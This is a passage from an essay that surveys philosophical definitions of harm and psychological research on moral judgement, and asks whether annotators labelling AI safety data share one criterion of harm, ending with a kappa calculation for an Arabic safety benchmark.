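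Hanna solves this with a separate rule for free acts. It compares the victim's welfare with what it would be in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, and the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Choking and dismembering are both ways for Knight to hurt Phil, so the rule compares Phil's actual welfare of 4 with the 10 he would have had if Knight had not hurt him, and the choking is harmful. The rule gives the right answer, but it makes harm depend on the attacker's mind as well as on what happens to the victim. Hanna accepts that if Knight had been unable to control himself, and choking Phil had been the only way to avoid dismembering him, the same choking would have benefited Phil overall.

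### Failures to give

Bradley's other case illustrates the omission problem. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so on the counterfactual account, Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because failing to benefit people is not the same as harming them.

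Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, though only slightly, and argues for this by comparing Batman's act with the Joker's. If the Joker's meddling harmed Robin, it did so by keeping him from getting the clubs, which happened only because Batman changed his mind. The two acts had the same effect on Robin, so either both harmed him or neither did. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are quicker to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it. They disapprove of the Joker's act because he is malicious, but not of Batman's, because he may do as he likes with his own clubs.

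The account does not count every withheld gift as a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, the idea may never have occurred to Batman, so Robin would not have had the car there either. Anyone who still objects to the verdict on the golf clubs could require a minimum loss for something to count as harm. However, Batman's change of mind would still harm Robin if the gift had been a large sum of money, and many people would find that just as odd.

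In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg think it is unclear whether Batman harmed Robin and suggest suspending judgement. That seems fair, since able philosophers take both sides, but an annotator who has to choose a label can't suspend judgement.

### Worse off than before, or simply badly off

Other accounts change the comparison or drop it. On the temporal account, people suffer harm if and only if they are worse off than they were before. Robin is as well off as he was before Batman changed his mind, so he has suffered no harm. But Johansson and Risberg describe a case in which a mother drugs her sick son to stop him from recovering. He is no worse off than before, so the account implies that he has suffered no harm, yet she has surely harmed him. The account also has trouble with people who have had a painful condition since birth, because they have never been better off.

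Non-comparative accounts define harm by the person's actual condition alone. Seana Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that conflicts substantially with the person's will. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no wills, and that masochists can suffer it willingly. Conversely, a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud may thwart the child's will without harming the child. On a simpler version, people suffer harm if and only if they are in a bad state, but a genius left with average intelligence after a brain injury has clearly suffered harm without being in a bad state.

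*Harm as negative prudential value*, a more recent non-comparative account, ties harm to whatever the individual disvalues, and counts a mouse's efforts to avoid being eaten as disvaluing. On this account, a delicious meal harms a vegan who does not know it contains animal products but would not harm a diner without those values, so physically identical events can harm one person and not another.

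Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts:

A person suffers harm if and only if they suffer ill-being or their well-being is lower than it was before.

Ill-being is welfare below a neutral level, and well-being is welfare above it. If the neutral level is 0, someone who has always been at −5 suffers harm under (i), and someone who falls from 15 to 5 suffers harm under (ii). Someone who stays at 8 and could have been at 10 suffers none. The accounts give these verdicts on four test cases:

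| Account | Someone breaks Tim's nose, and others would have done it otherwise | Batman keeps the clubs | A person has a painful condition from birth | A genius loses some intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm | Harm | Harm only if the person could have existed without it | Harm |
| Temporal | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Non-comparative (bad state) | Harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
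| Hybrid | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |

The hybrid account agrees with most people's intuitions in all four, partly because Unruh separates suffering harm from harming. A doctor who slows a dying patient's decline leaves the patient worse off than before. The patient suffers harm, but the doctor did not necessarily inflict it.

Other cases are harder for the hybrid account. It implies that if Ann stops Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won, Bob suffers no harm, and Unruh accepts this. Death is also a problem, because it is unclear in what sense a dead person is worse off than before. And because the definition joins two clauses with "or", it looks like two criteria. Unruh answers that both clauses describe an adverse effect on a person's actual welfare, whereas someone who misses a benefit is only worse off than in an imagined alternative.

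### Bradley's proposal to drop the notion

Bradley found no account of harm that passed all the tests, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble", and concluded that moral theory should replace it with more coherent concepts. A philosopher who agrees has a good reason to accept step 2, because if moral theorists have been using a jumble for a century, annotators are unlikely to be using anything more coherent.

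Johansson and Risberg doubt that the failure of existing definitions shows that harm is a collection of unrelated things. If anything, the golf clubs example suggests the opposite, because Bradley's complaint there is that the counterfactual account counts too much as harm, and a definition with more alternatives would count even more. Johansson and Risberg also use Bradley's own diagnosis against the proposal. Bradley, like Hanna, thinks that moral disapproval distorts intuitions about harm. If so, a defender of a tidy definition may discount some of the intuitions that conflict with it.

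Their own definition of harming someone is adversely affecting that person's well-being. People can do this by punching, threatening or humiliating someone, but harm is still one concept, just as murder is one concept whether it is committed by poisoning or shooting. This reply resembles Quine and Sainsbury's defence of a single notion of truth.

The definition avoids the pre-emption problem because an event can affect something adversely even if another event would have done the same. A stock market crash damages the economy whether or not a second crash was about to happen. But Johansson and Risberg do not define "adversely affect", and they suspect that no single fact makes an effect adverse in every case. An effect may be adverse sometimes because of what the event causes and sometimes because of what would have happened otherwise. Harm would then resemble truth as moderate pluralists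 see it.

That common core rules out very little until someone decides which effects are adverse, and the rival accounts disagree about which effects those are. In the survey *What Harm Means* (2026), Zhou still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

### Comparisons set by the conversation

Norcross thinks it is a mistake to search for the right comparison. On his contextualist view, an act harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate.

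In Norcross's example, a father leaves half of his estate to his son, who would have inherited all of it without a will. If people are discussing how the son had planned to invest the whole estate, they naturally compare half with everything, and can truly say that the will harmed him. If they are discussing how badly he treated his father, they may compare half with nothing, and can truly say that the will benefited him. Neither group is mistaken about the will or its effects.

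One argument for this view is that "if the act had not been performed" has no satisfactory reading. It could mean that the agent does nothing, that the agent is absent, or that the agent does whatever happens in the closest possible world. Knight's choking of Phil counts against the third reading. Norcross argues against the other two by imagining a desk with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, each lower number reduces it more, and button 0 prevents it completely. If an agent presses 99, the victim is slightly better off than if the agent had done nothing or been absent. Both readings therefore imply that the agent has benefited the victim, which Norcross thinks is absurd.

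Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, agrees that the closest-world reading fails but defends the other two. On both, pressing 99 benefits the victim slightly, though the agent can still be called a monster for not pressing 0. Eggleston supports this with a mirror-image case in which Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure if nobody presses a button. Button 99 reduces his pleasure slightly, and lower numbers reduce it more. Angela presses 99. She has chosen the least bad button, but she has still harmed Vincent by taking away some of his pleasure. Eggleston also considers adding buttons to the original desk that make the agony worse. If these turn pressing 99 from a harm into a benefit, Norcross's verdict depends too heavily on options that the agent never took.

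Eggleston's other objections concern language. If contextualism were true, someone could correctly say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act was not harmful," which sounds like a contradiction. Competent speakers also know that "I" and "here" refer to different things on different occasions, so it would be strange if they had not noticed that "harm" works similarly. Johansson and Risberg add that someone tall among colleagues may not be tall among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is still harmful even in a conversation about deaths.

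These are good reasons to doubt that the meaning of "harm" shifts from one conversation to the next, but they do not establish that everyone shares a baseline. Eggleston's readings deal well with the golf clubs, because Robin would not have received any if Batman had done nothing. But a parent who lets a baby starve is also doing nothing, so comparing what happened with what would have happened if the parent had done nothing shows no harm. Some failures to act do seem to be harms, and a definition has to distinguish them from Batman's failure to give Robin the clubs.

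### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, draw this distinction with a default level of welfare. They also replace the simple comparison between worlds with a more careful notion of cause. In their definition, choosing x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if x and o both happened, and if switching to x′ while holding certain other facts as they actually were would have produced o′. (The cause must also have no irrelevant parts.)

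The phrase about other facts solves the pre-emption problem. In Batman's case, one actual fact is that the cannonball does not kill him, because he is already dead when it hits. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, even though he would have died without it.

Let u(o) be the utility of outcome o for the person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the default utility. Choosing x harms the person if there is an alternative x′ for which the actual outcome o meets two conditions:

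H1. u(o) < d.

H2. For some outcome o′, choosing x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It strictly harms the person if a further condition holds:

H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would actually have led to.

Suppose Robin's welfare is 8 out of 10 if Batman keeps the golf clubs and 10 if Batman gives them away. Dividing by 10 gives 0.8 and 1 on the required scale. Keeping the clubs rather than giving them away causes an outcome of 0.8 rather than 1, so H2 holds. H3 also holds, because giving them away would have led to 1. Whether keeping the clubs counts as harm therefore depends on H1, which compares 0.8 with the default.

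| What Robin could expect | Default d | Is 0.8 < d? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since gifts are optional | 0.8 | No | No harm |
| The clubs, because of a promise or custom | 1 | Yes | Harm |

On the counterfactual account, both rows show a loss of 2 points and therefore harm. Beckers and colleagues suggest how custom could put Robin in the second row. If Batman is a professional golfer and has bought Robin, his long-serving caddy, new clubs at the start of every season, Robin can reasonably expect a set this year. In their other example, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips and nearly always get them, the default includes a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the customer does no harm. The causes, effects and utilities can be the same in both restaurants,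 so this is a clear case of the cultural variation that step 2 predicts.

Obligations can also set the default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that a shop clerk who withholds golf clubs harms a customer who has already paid for them. Withholding the clubs from Robin would plausibly harm him too if he had been promised them. However, a default that depends on what people owe one another brings morality into the definition of harm, which violates Bradley's requirement that a definition not assume that harming is wrong. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default, and count this flexibility as an advantage. They would explain a dispute about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia as a dispute about the right default.

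Whether an act counts as strict harm also depends on which alternatives were available. In another of their examples, Bob is injured when his self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 if the car had done nothing and 1 if he had escaped injury. With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because its only alternative, doing nothing, would have been worse for him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If alerting him counts as an available alternative, the car strictly harmed him.

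Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default utility, and they doubt that any single formula fits every case. They describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Intuitively, the theft harms Bob, but the shooting arguably does not. If the default in both cases is that nobody robs or attacks Bob, the definition by Beckers and colleagues classifies both as harm but not strict harm. A lower default for the shooting would distinguish the cases, but only because someone had chosen it to fit the intuition.

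Measuring harm against a default action can also give the wrong answer. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug and sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. Prescribing that drug is the obvious default, so comparing the doctor's choice with the default shows no difference and therefore no harm, although the drug clearly harmed the patient.

### Three sources of variety

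The cases so far differ in what people lose, in the baselines for measuring the loss, and in the norms that make a loss wrongful. Someone arguing that harm is many things can easily confuse these three kinds of difference.

A single criterion of harm can cover different goods. A broken arm, an empty bank account and a ruined reputation can all lower a person's welfare below the same baseline. A long list of hazards is therefore weak evidence for step 2. However, people disagree about what welfare is. If someone spies on a neighbour who never finds out, a person who equates welfare with pleasure may see no loss, while a person who values privacy for its own sake does. Both apply the same rule but measure welfare differently. If neither measure is correct, welfare would be another source of plurality.

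Two annotators can agree that Robin's welfare is 8, was 8 before and would have been 10 with the clubs, and still disagree about whether he was harmed, because one compares his welfare with what it was and the other with what it would have been. Neither has overlooked a fact or misjudged his welfare. Even if there is a single rule, that harm is a fall below the baseline, nobody can apply it without a baseline, and people in different places may supply different ones.

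What counts as harm can also vary with the norms that make harms wrongful. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished setbacks to someone's interests from wrongs. Boxers who agree to a fight may injure each other without wronging each other, while a trespasser who crosses a field without damaging it wrongs the owner but hardly sets back the owner's interests. In ordinary speech, any serious setback can count as harm, but in the sense Feinberg thought relevant to criminal law, only setbacks that are also wrongs count. Harm in this sense therefore depends on whichever norms of consent, property and privacy determine what is a wrong.

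Philosophers disagree about whether these norms belong in the definition. Bradley and Hanna would leave them out, since a falling boulder injures a person just as badly whether or not someone pushed it. Rabenberg holds that losing a thousand dollars harms a billionaire equally whether the money goes missing or is stolen, though only the theft wrongs the billionaire. Joseph Raz, whom Tahzib quotes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, thought that harm gets its specific meaning from the moral theory it belongs to. In medicine, Jerome Wakefield defines mental disorders as harmful dysfunctions and, according to *On Harm* (2021), treats "harmful" as a value term based on social norms.

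Even a purely welfare-based definition of harm would not settle how annotators use the word. Among the five requests in the opening table, the injury would count as harmful. The home address would count if the user is likely to stalk or threaten the former colleague, and the joke would count if it humiliates people or makes others treat them worse. The cannabis would count if it damages the buyer's health, but the law in the buyer's city would matter only through its consequences, such as a prison sentence. The explicit scene need not lower anyone's welfare, so an annotator using the counterfactual account would have to label that request harmless, even if the developer's guidelines listed sexual content as a hazard.

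## Experiments on whether people judge harm by one template

An annotator may call the explicit scene harmful even if it lowers nobody's welfare. Perhaps the annotator uses "harmful" for breaches of sexual propriety, or sees a victim, such as readers who become dependent on these stories or a society that grows coarser. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s over which kind of explanation is right, though mostly for moral condemnation in general.

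### Two theories of moral judgement

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, holds that evolution prepared people to moralise several separate concerns. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* lists five: care/harm (preventing suffering), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and tradition, and purity (sacredness and avoiding what disgusts). On this theory, people can condemn an act as impure or disloyal without believing that it harms anyone. Liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, and conservatives endorse the other three more strongly. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that people who answer a questionnaire as a "typical" liberal or conservative get the direction of these differences right but exaggerate their size.

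The theory of dyadic morality, which Kurt Gray developed with several colleagues, replaces the separate concerns with a single template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The better an act fits the template, the more immoral it seems. People need very little information to apply it. When they read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, they conclude that he did something wrong, although the verb is invented. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues give two extreme examples in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*. A chief executive who burns a child alive fits the template almost perfectly, while a teething baby who bites a prizefighter's calloused hand hardly fits it at all. Gray and other supporters of the theory accept that people care about loyalty and purity, but think people care about them because violations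 seem to lead to harm.

In Moral Foundations Theory, care/harm is a single foundation, so the theory supports step 2 of the argument, that harm has several criteria, only if annotators also label an item "harmful" when it violates one of the other foundations. A list of hazards that includes explicit sex encourages them to do so. If the theory of dyadic morality is right, annotators who label all five requests in the opening table harmful may be applying one criterion, in which case step 2 is mistaken.

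### Wrongs without victims

The case for separate moral foundations began with interviews the anthropologist Richard Shweder conducted in Chicago and India. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins in India condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*). The Brahmins spoke of polluting the soul, which sounds like a norm of purity. But they also believed the meal would keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which makes the father a victim.

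In 1993 Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote stories meant to have no victims. In one, a family eats its dog after the dog dies in an accident. In others, a woman cleans her bathroom with an old national flag, and a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. The researchers asked richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone in the stories was hurt, who, and how. Most of the richer Philadelphians tolerated the acts, while most of the poorer people in Recife condemned them. Yet rich and poor differed little in how often they said someone was hurt. The researchers concluded that some people's morality extends beyond harm.

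De Villiers-Botha argues in *Haidt et al.’s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* that this question about hurt cannot support the conclusion. "Hurt" suggests pain or injury, which is narrower than harm, especially next to a control story in which a girl hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing. "Anyone" suggests an individual, so a participant who thought the act harmed God or the community could honestly answer no. The researchers also asked whether seeing the act would bother the participants, and on average 73% said the disgusting stories would. Anyone who counts offence as a harm could have condemned those acts as harmful.

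De Villiers-Botha also points to two other control stories. Poorer participants judged a boy who ignored his school's uniform rule more harshly than a man who ate with his hands, as if breaking the rule harmed the school. But we would expect the same difference if authority were a separate moral foundation. The criticism therefore shows only that participants could have had harm in mind.

Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) provided more direct evidence in five studies of supposedly harmless wrongs such as masturbation. Participants saw victims in these acts, particularly when they had to answer quickly, and reading about the acts brought ideas of harm to mind. The researchers called this dyadic completion, meaning that people who think an act is wrong perceive a victim even if none is obvious. On their account, people see harm automatically and need effort to judge such an act harmless. *Health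 Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites another study, in which 40% of participants said that defiling a dead animal could harm the animal, 35% said it could harm the person who did it, and 5% said it could harm society.

Haidt had drawn the opposite lesson from interviews about consensual sex between siblings. Participants said the sex was wrong and mentioned possible harms, such as deformed children. The interviewer rejected each one, for example because the siblings used contraception, until the participants ran out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and concluded that intuition, not reasoning about harm, had produced the verdict. But perceptions of harm can be intuitive too, and people may still see a harm they cannot defend in an argument. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues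 (2021) argue more simply that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without discussing why, so they have no practice at giving reasons. People also struggle to explain why an imaginary creature is or is not a cat. Dumbfounding is therefore poor evidence for either theory.

### Purity as a separate kind of wrong

If harm and purity are separate concerns, people should judge violations of them differently, and to some extent they do. *Is morality unified?* (2011) reports distinct neural systems for judging harm, dishonesty and disgust. Other researchers have linked harm violations to anger and purity violations to disgust, and found that people give less weight to a wrongdoer's intentions when judging purity violations.

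These comparisons have a flaw, because the harmful acts usually have a victim other than the agent and the impure acts usually do not. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* (Chakroff, Dungan and Young, 2013) separated the kind of act from whom it affects in an online experiment with 331 Americans. Each participant read four scenarios of one type. The acts were harmful or impure, affected the agent or someone else, and were intentional or accidental. Participants rated them on seven-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for damage and anger into a harmfulness score, and those for unnaturalness and disgust into an impurity score.

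| Acts | Harmfulness | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Impure | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Directed at someone else | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Directed at oneself | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The kind of act accounted for about 25% of the variation in the gap between the two scores, once the other factors are set aside, while the target accounted for about 4%. This favours the view that people judge acts by separate concerns. But participants rated impure acts as practically no less harmful than harmful ones, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.76, as supporters of a single template would expect.

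The target of an act also explained some of what psychologists had attributed to purity. After the researchers removed the overlap between the harmfulness and impurity scores, participants rated harmful acts against oneself as more impure than harmful. Conservatives were harsher than liberals mainly about acts directed at oneself, whether harmful or impure. One weakness is that anger correlated with disgust and unnaturalness at least as strongly as with damage, so the harmfulness score partly measures general disapproval.

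Gray and colleagues doubt that purity is a single concern. In papers published between 1990 and 2019, they found about nine understandings of it, ranging from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. Researchers had used the term to cover selling one's soul, living in an untidy home and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match. Gray and colleagues say these acts mainly share the lack of an obvious victim. Many are also strange, which alone could change how people judge them.

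This is a serious problem for the purity foundation, but a similar complaint applies to dyadic morality. De Villiers-Botha notes that Gray has counted bodily injury, emotional damage and spiritual destruction as harm. If purity is too varied to be one basis of moral judgement, supporters of the template have to explain what makes these three a single kind of harm.

### Different victims

A theory that everyone applies the same template also has to explain why people disagree so much about politics. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, propose that people differ in their "assumptions of vulnerability", their beliefs about who or what is especially susceptible to harm, victimisation and mistreatment. They tested this in twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives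 see different victims* (2026).

The main studies used four groups of targets: the Environment, such as coral reefs; the Othered, such as illegal immigrants and transgender people; the Powerful, such as police officers and chief executives; and the Divine, such as God and the Bible. Liberals rated the Environment and the Othered as more vulnerable than conservatives did, and conservatives gave higher ratings to the Powerful and the Divine. The pattern held among 1,832 religious Americans, and among 403 people who read only abstract definitions of the four groups. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes several studies that linked these beliefs to judgements and choices:

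| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Rate how immoral six acts were, such as burning an American flag, and how vulnerable their targets were | Perceived vulnerability predicted moral judgements better than political orientation did |
| 484 | Take positions on eight political issues and complete a moral foundations questionnaire | Vulnerability ratings explained differences that the foundations did not |
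| 278 | Guess quickly whether ambiguous symbols meant something vulnerable, after seeing words for the targets | Guesses closely matched the participants' stated beliefs |
| 186 | Choose which real charities should receive money | People favoured charities for targets they considered vulnerable |
| 506 | Judge a rich executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person, in some cases after writing about how vulnerable one of them was | The refusal seemed less immoral after writing about the executive and more immoral after writing about the homeless person |

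The left and right disagree mostly in degree. Womick told Dolan that people at both political extremes ranked transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, though the gap was much wider on the left. According to the University at Buffalo summary, however, conservatives see all the groups as equally vulnerable.

Womick and colleagues also accuse Moral Foundations Theory of circularity. Its questionnaire uses questions about sex and religion to measure purity, and researchers then use the score to explain opinions about sex and religion. Assumptions of vulnerability are meant to avoid this, because believing that children are easily hurt is not a moral judgment. But the questions also cover mistreatment and victimisation, and mistreating people means treating them wrongly. Someone may rate police officers as vulnerable to mistreatment because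 they already think that officers deserve more respect. The executive experiment partly answers this worry, since the researchers assigned the writing task at random. However, writing about the executive's troubles could also have made participants more forgiving in general.

Liberals and conservatives seem to disagree somewhat even when they are judging the same target. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports two studies in which conservatives endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals did, even when the questions specified a politically moderate group. The target did matter for care, which conservatives endorsed more strongly than liberals did when the group was conservative. These results support the view that liberals and conservatives differ both in whom they see as victims and in which moral concerns they hold. Womick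 and colleagues recruited only Americans, so it is also unclear whether their account would explain the differences that Shweder found in India.

### Stretching harm, and citing it afterwards

Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Graham and Ditto, who support Moral Foundations Theory, object that Gray and colleagues advertise a bold claim but test a modest one. The bold claim is that all morality reduces to harm, and the modest one is that harm is the most common or accessible moral concern. They accept the modest claim for Western cultures, and they also accept dyadic completion. In their view, supporters of the bold claim can defend it only by counting any offence against a person, group, institution or soul as harm.

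Haidt and colleagues also criticise seven experiments from 2015 in which Schein and Gray found few significant differences between liberals' and conservatives' moral judgements. The samples had only 79 to 111 participants, and Schein and Gray grouped moderates with conservatives, which would tend to hide a real difference. Haidt and colleagues add that fairness repeatedly emerged as a concern that harm did not explain. De Villiers-Botha, who is more sympathetic to a harm-based morality, argues that the template's definition depends on the word "damage", and that unless someone defines that word independently, researchers can fit any wrong to the template.

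A partial reply is that participants decide for themselves what is harmful, and their answers can contradict the theory, as some did in Pratt and colleagues' work on health. In a survey of 498 Americans, people agreed most strongly that poor health harms oneself (5.44 out of 7) and less strongly that it harms other people (4.59). The researchers then asked another 700 people how far they saw health as a moral issue. The researchers expected harm to oneself, to others and to society all to predict the answers, but only harm to others did, accounting for 25% of the variation. A general tendency to feel disgust had no significant effect.

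A follow-up with 196 people covered eight specific issues, including smoking, exercise and flu vaccination. Harm to others predicted moralisation of seven of them, with standardised effects from 0.21 to 0.55. The exception was access to health insurance, where harm to oneself was the only predictor. So the template does not fit everything people call harmful. Most people think that neglecting one's health is harmful, but this belief did little to make it a moral issue for them unless they also thought the neglect harmed someone else.

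Another objection is that people condemn first and cite harm afterwards. Dyadic completion strengthens this objection, because it implies that condemning an act leads people to see victims. Perceived harm and condemnation would then be correlated even if perceived harm never caused condemnation. Supporters of the template hold that causation runs in both directions. To test whether harm affects condemnation, researchers have to change the harm and see whether people's judgments change.

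Pratt and colleagues did this with a story about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. The illness was either highly contagious or not contagious, and Jordan either had oozing boils or looked healthy. Among 196 participants, contagiousness accounted for 34% of the variation in how much people saw the behaviour as a moral issue, while the boils accounted for 0.2%, which was not significant. In another experiment, 282 people read about Jordan starting or stopping a sleeping pill, which few people have moral views about. They then read that the choice would cause, or prevent, about 2,000 traffic deaths a year among people who make it. Here too, linking the choice to harm led people to moralise it.

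These experiments are good evidence that harm can turn an act into a moral issue, but weaker evidence that only harm can. Moral Foundations Theory predicts the same result, because infecting a crowd is a standard violation of its care/harm foundation. The boils made Jordan disgusting to look at, but going out with boils is not the kind of sacrilege or sexual taboo that the purity foundation mainly covers. A stricter test would change how sacrilegious an act seems while keeping its perceived harm constant, which is difficult if people imagine victims automatically.

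### Six possible unifying features

Even if harm doesn't unify moral judgements, something else might. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley (2014), in *Are moral judgments unified?*, looked for a feature that is both common and peculiar to them, so that all moral judgements have it and other judgements do not. They considered six levels at which such a feature might exist:

| Level | What moral judgements might share |
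|---|---|
| Content | A subject, such as harm |
| Phenomenology | The way they feel to the person judging |
| Force | A special kind of authority over what people do |
| Form | A logical structure, such as applying to everyone |
| Function | A purpose, such as making cooperation possible |
| Brain mechanisms | A neural system used for nothing else |

They concluded that moral judgements are not unified at any of these levels. The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. For example, the suggestion that all moral obligations feel like demands is too narrow if even one obligation does not feel like a demand, and too broad if a rule of etiquette does.

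Sinnott-Armstrong (2017), in *The Disunity of Morality*, compares morality to memory. Psychologists once treated memory as one thing, but now study several separate phenomena, such as knowing that a bat is a mammal, remembering a bat from yesterday and remembering how to ride a bicycle. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley want psychologists to divide moral judgements into carefully defined groups in the same way. Sackris and Larsen, in *Are there “Moral” Judgments?*, also find serious shortcomings in attempts to define moral judgements as a distinct type.

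This conclusion is about moral judgement, whereas step 2 is about harm. Even if harm were completely unified, it might not unify morality. Some moral judgements may not involve harm, as when people condemn sacrilege they consider harmless, and some judgements about harm, such as "Smoking damages the lungs", need not be moral. So someone who accepts disunity in moral judgement at all six levels can still believe that harm has a common core.

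De Villiers-Botha adds that philosophers who infer the disunity of morality from moral psychology, including Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley, have relied on the 1993 study with the unclear question about hurt. A flaw in that study would weaken some of the evidence for disunity of content, but not the arguments about form or function. Quigley (2015) goes further, claiming that norms of loyalty, authority and purity are morally relevant only because they tend to promote welfare, especially by preventing harm, and that conservatives are implicitly committed to this view. But this is a claim about which norms deserve respect, and even if it is true, people could still mistakenly condemn acts on other grounds.

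McHugh and colleagues reject both separate foundations and a single template. They compare "morally wrong" to the category of things to pack in a suitcase, which people form for a purpose and get better at using with practice. On this account, children learn that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong, and later group such cases together as causing harm. The general idea of harm would then be a product of many earlier verdicts rather than the rule behind them. If people learn to use "harmful" this way, the mirroring assumption in step 3 has a problem, because there may be no criterion for a model to mirror, only many examples that resemble one another to varying degrees.

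### One template with contested inputs

Step 2 combines two claims, that harm has several criteria and that these vary with context and culture. The work on vulnerability suggests how judgements of harm could vary between cultures even if there is only one criterion. Suppose two annotators score an insulting message by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, for the sender's intent, the damage and the target's vulnerability. They label the message harmful if the score is above 0.2. They agree that intent is 1 and damage is 0.5, and disagree only about vulnerability. (The numbers and the formula are invented for illustration.)

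| Target of the insult | Vulnerability according to A | A's score and label | Vulnerability according to B | B's score and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 0.9 | 0.45, harmful | 0.6 | 0.30, harmful |
| Police officer | 0.2 | 0.10, harmless | 0.5 | 0.25, harmful |

Both annotators consider the immigrant more vulnerable, but they label the insult to the police officer differently. Someone who saw only the labels might think that B has an additional norm of respect for authority, even though both annotators used the same formula. Conversely, two annotators who applied the same five norms in the same way would agree about every item. Agreement or disagreement alone therefore does not show whether people judge harm by one norm or several.

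*Representations of moral violations* similarly distinguishes between whether an act, such as stealing a wallet, is a moral violation and which features people associate with moral violations. People can disagree about which acts are moral violations and still associate the same features with moral violations.

How far the template unifies harm depends on what the annotators disagree about. The Brahmins and the Chicagoans might have reached the same verdict on the chicken if they had agreed about what happens to a father's soul, so their disagreement could be about facts. Disagreement about whether unnoticed spying damages a neighbour depends instead on how people value privacy. If annotators use norms of privacy, fairness and propriety to decide what counts as damage, the template still contains the several criteria of step 2. Harm would then be unified only in the thin sense in which truth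 is unified by the property of being true in some way or other.

Questionnaires have trouble detecting whether people judge harm by one template, because they usually leave "harmful" undefined. Participants might call an act harmful whenever it breaks any of five unrelated norms, and call it immoral for the same reason. Their ratings of harm and immorality would then match almost perfectly, although the acts had nothing else in common. A strong correlation between the two ratings could therefore arise whether people use one criterion of harm or five.

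People can also be wrong about harm. Pratt and colleagues recall a nineteenth-century claim, attributed to Adam Clarke, that masturbation had produced worse results than plague, war or smallpox. Readers who believed this thought masturbation had many victims. A psychologist could have predicted their moral judgments from that belief, but that would not have made masturbation harmful.

The template is also narrower than harm as most of the philosophers define it, because it requires an intentional agent, and an earthquake can harm people without one. It therefore fits wrongful harm better than harm in general. It does not settle which comparison a definition of harm should use, so people who share the template can still disagree about Batman's golf clubs.

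## How far people agree in rating harm and in rating truth

If "harmful" covers several norms that vary with culture, while "true" has one criterion, people should disagree more about harm than about truth. Their disagreements about harm should also correlate with their values and backgrounds. Researchers have collected many thousands of ratings that bear on these predictions, mostly to train or test safety filters and fact-checking systems.

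### Measuring agreement

Percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people who label items at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of items on which two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a collection of Arabic prompts for safety tests, two annotators judged whether each of 500 prompts was harmful, and they agreed on 94.4%. They called about 81% of the prompts harmful, so they would have agreed on about 69% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.944 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or 0.82.

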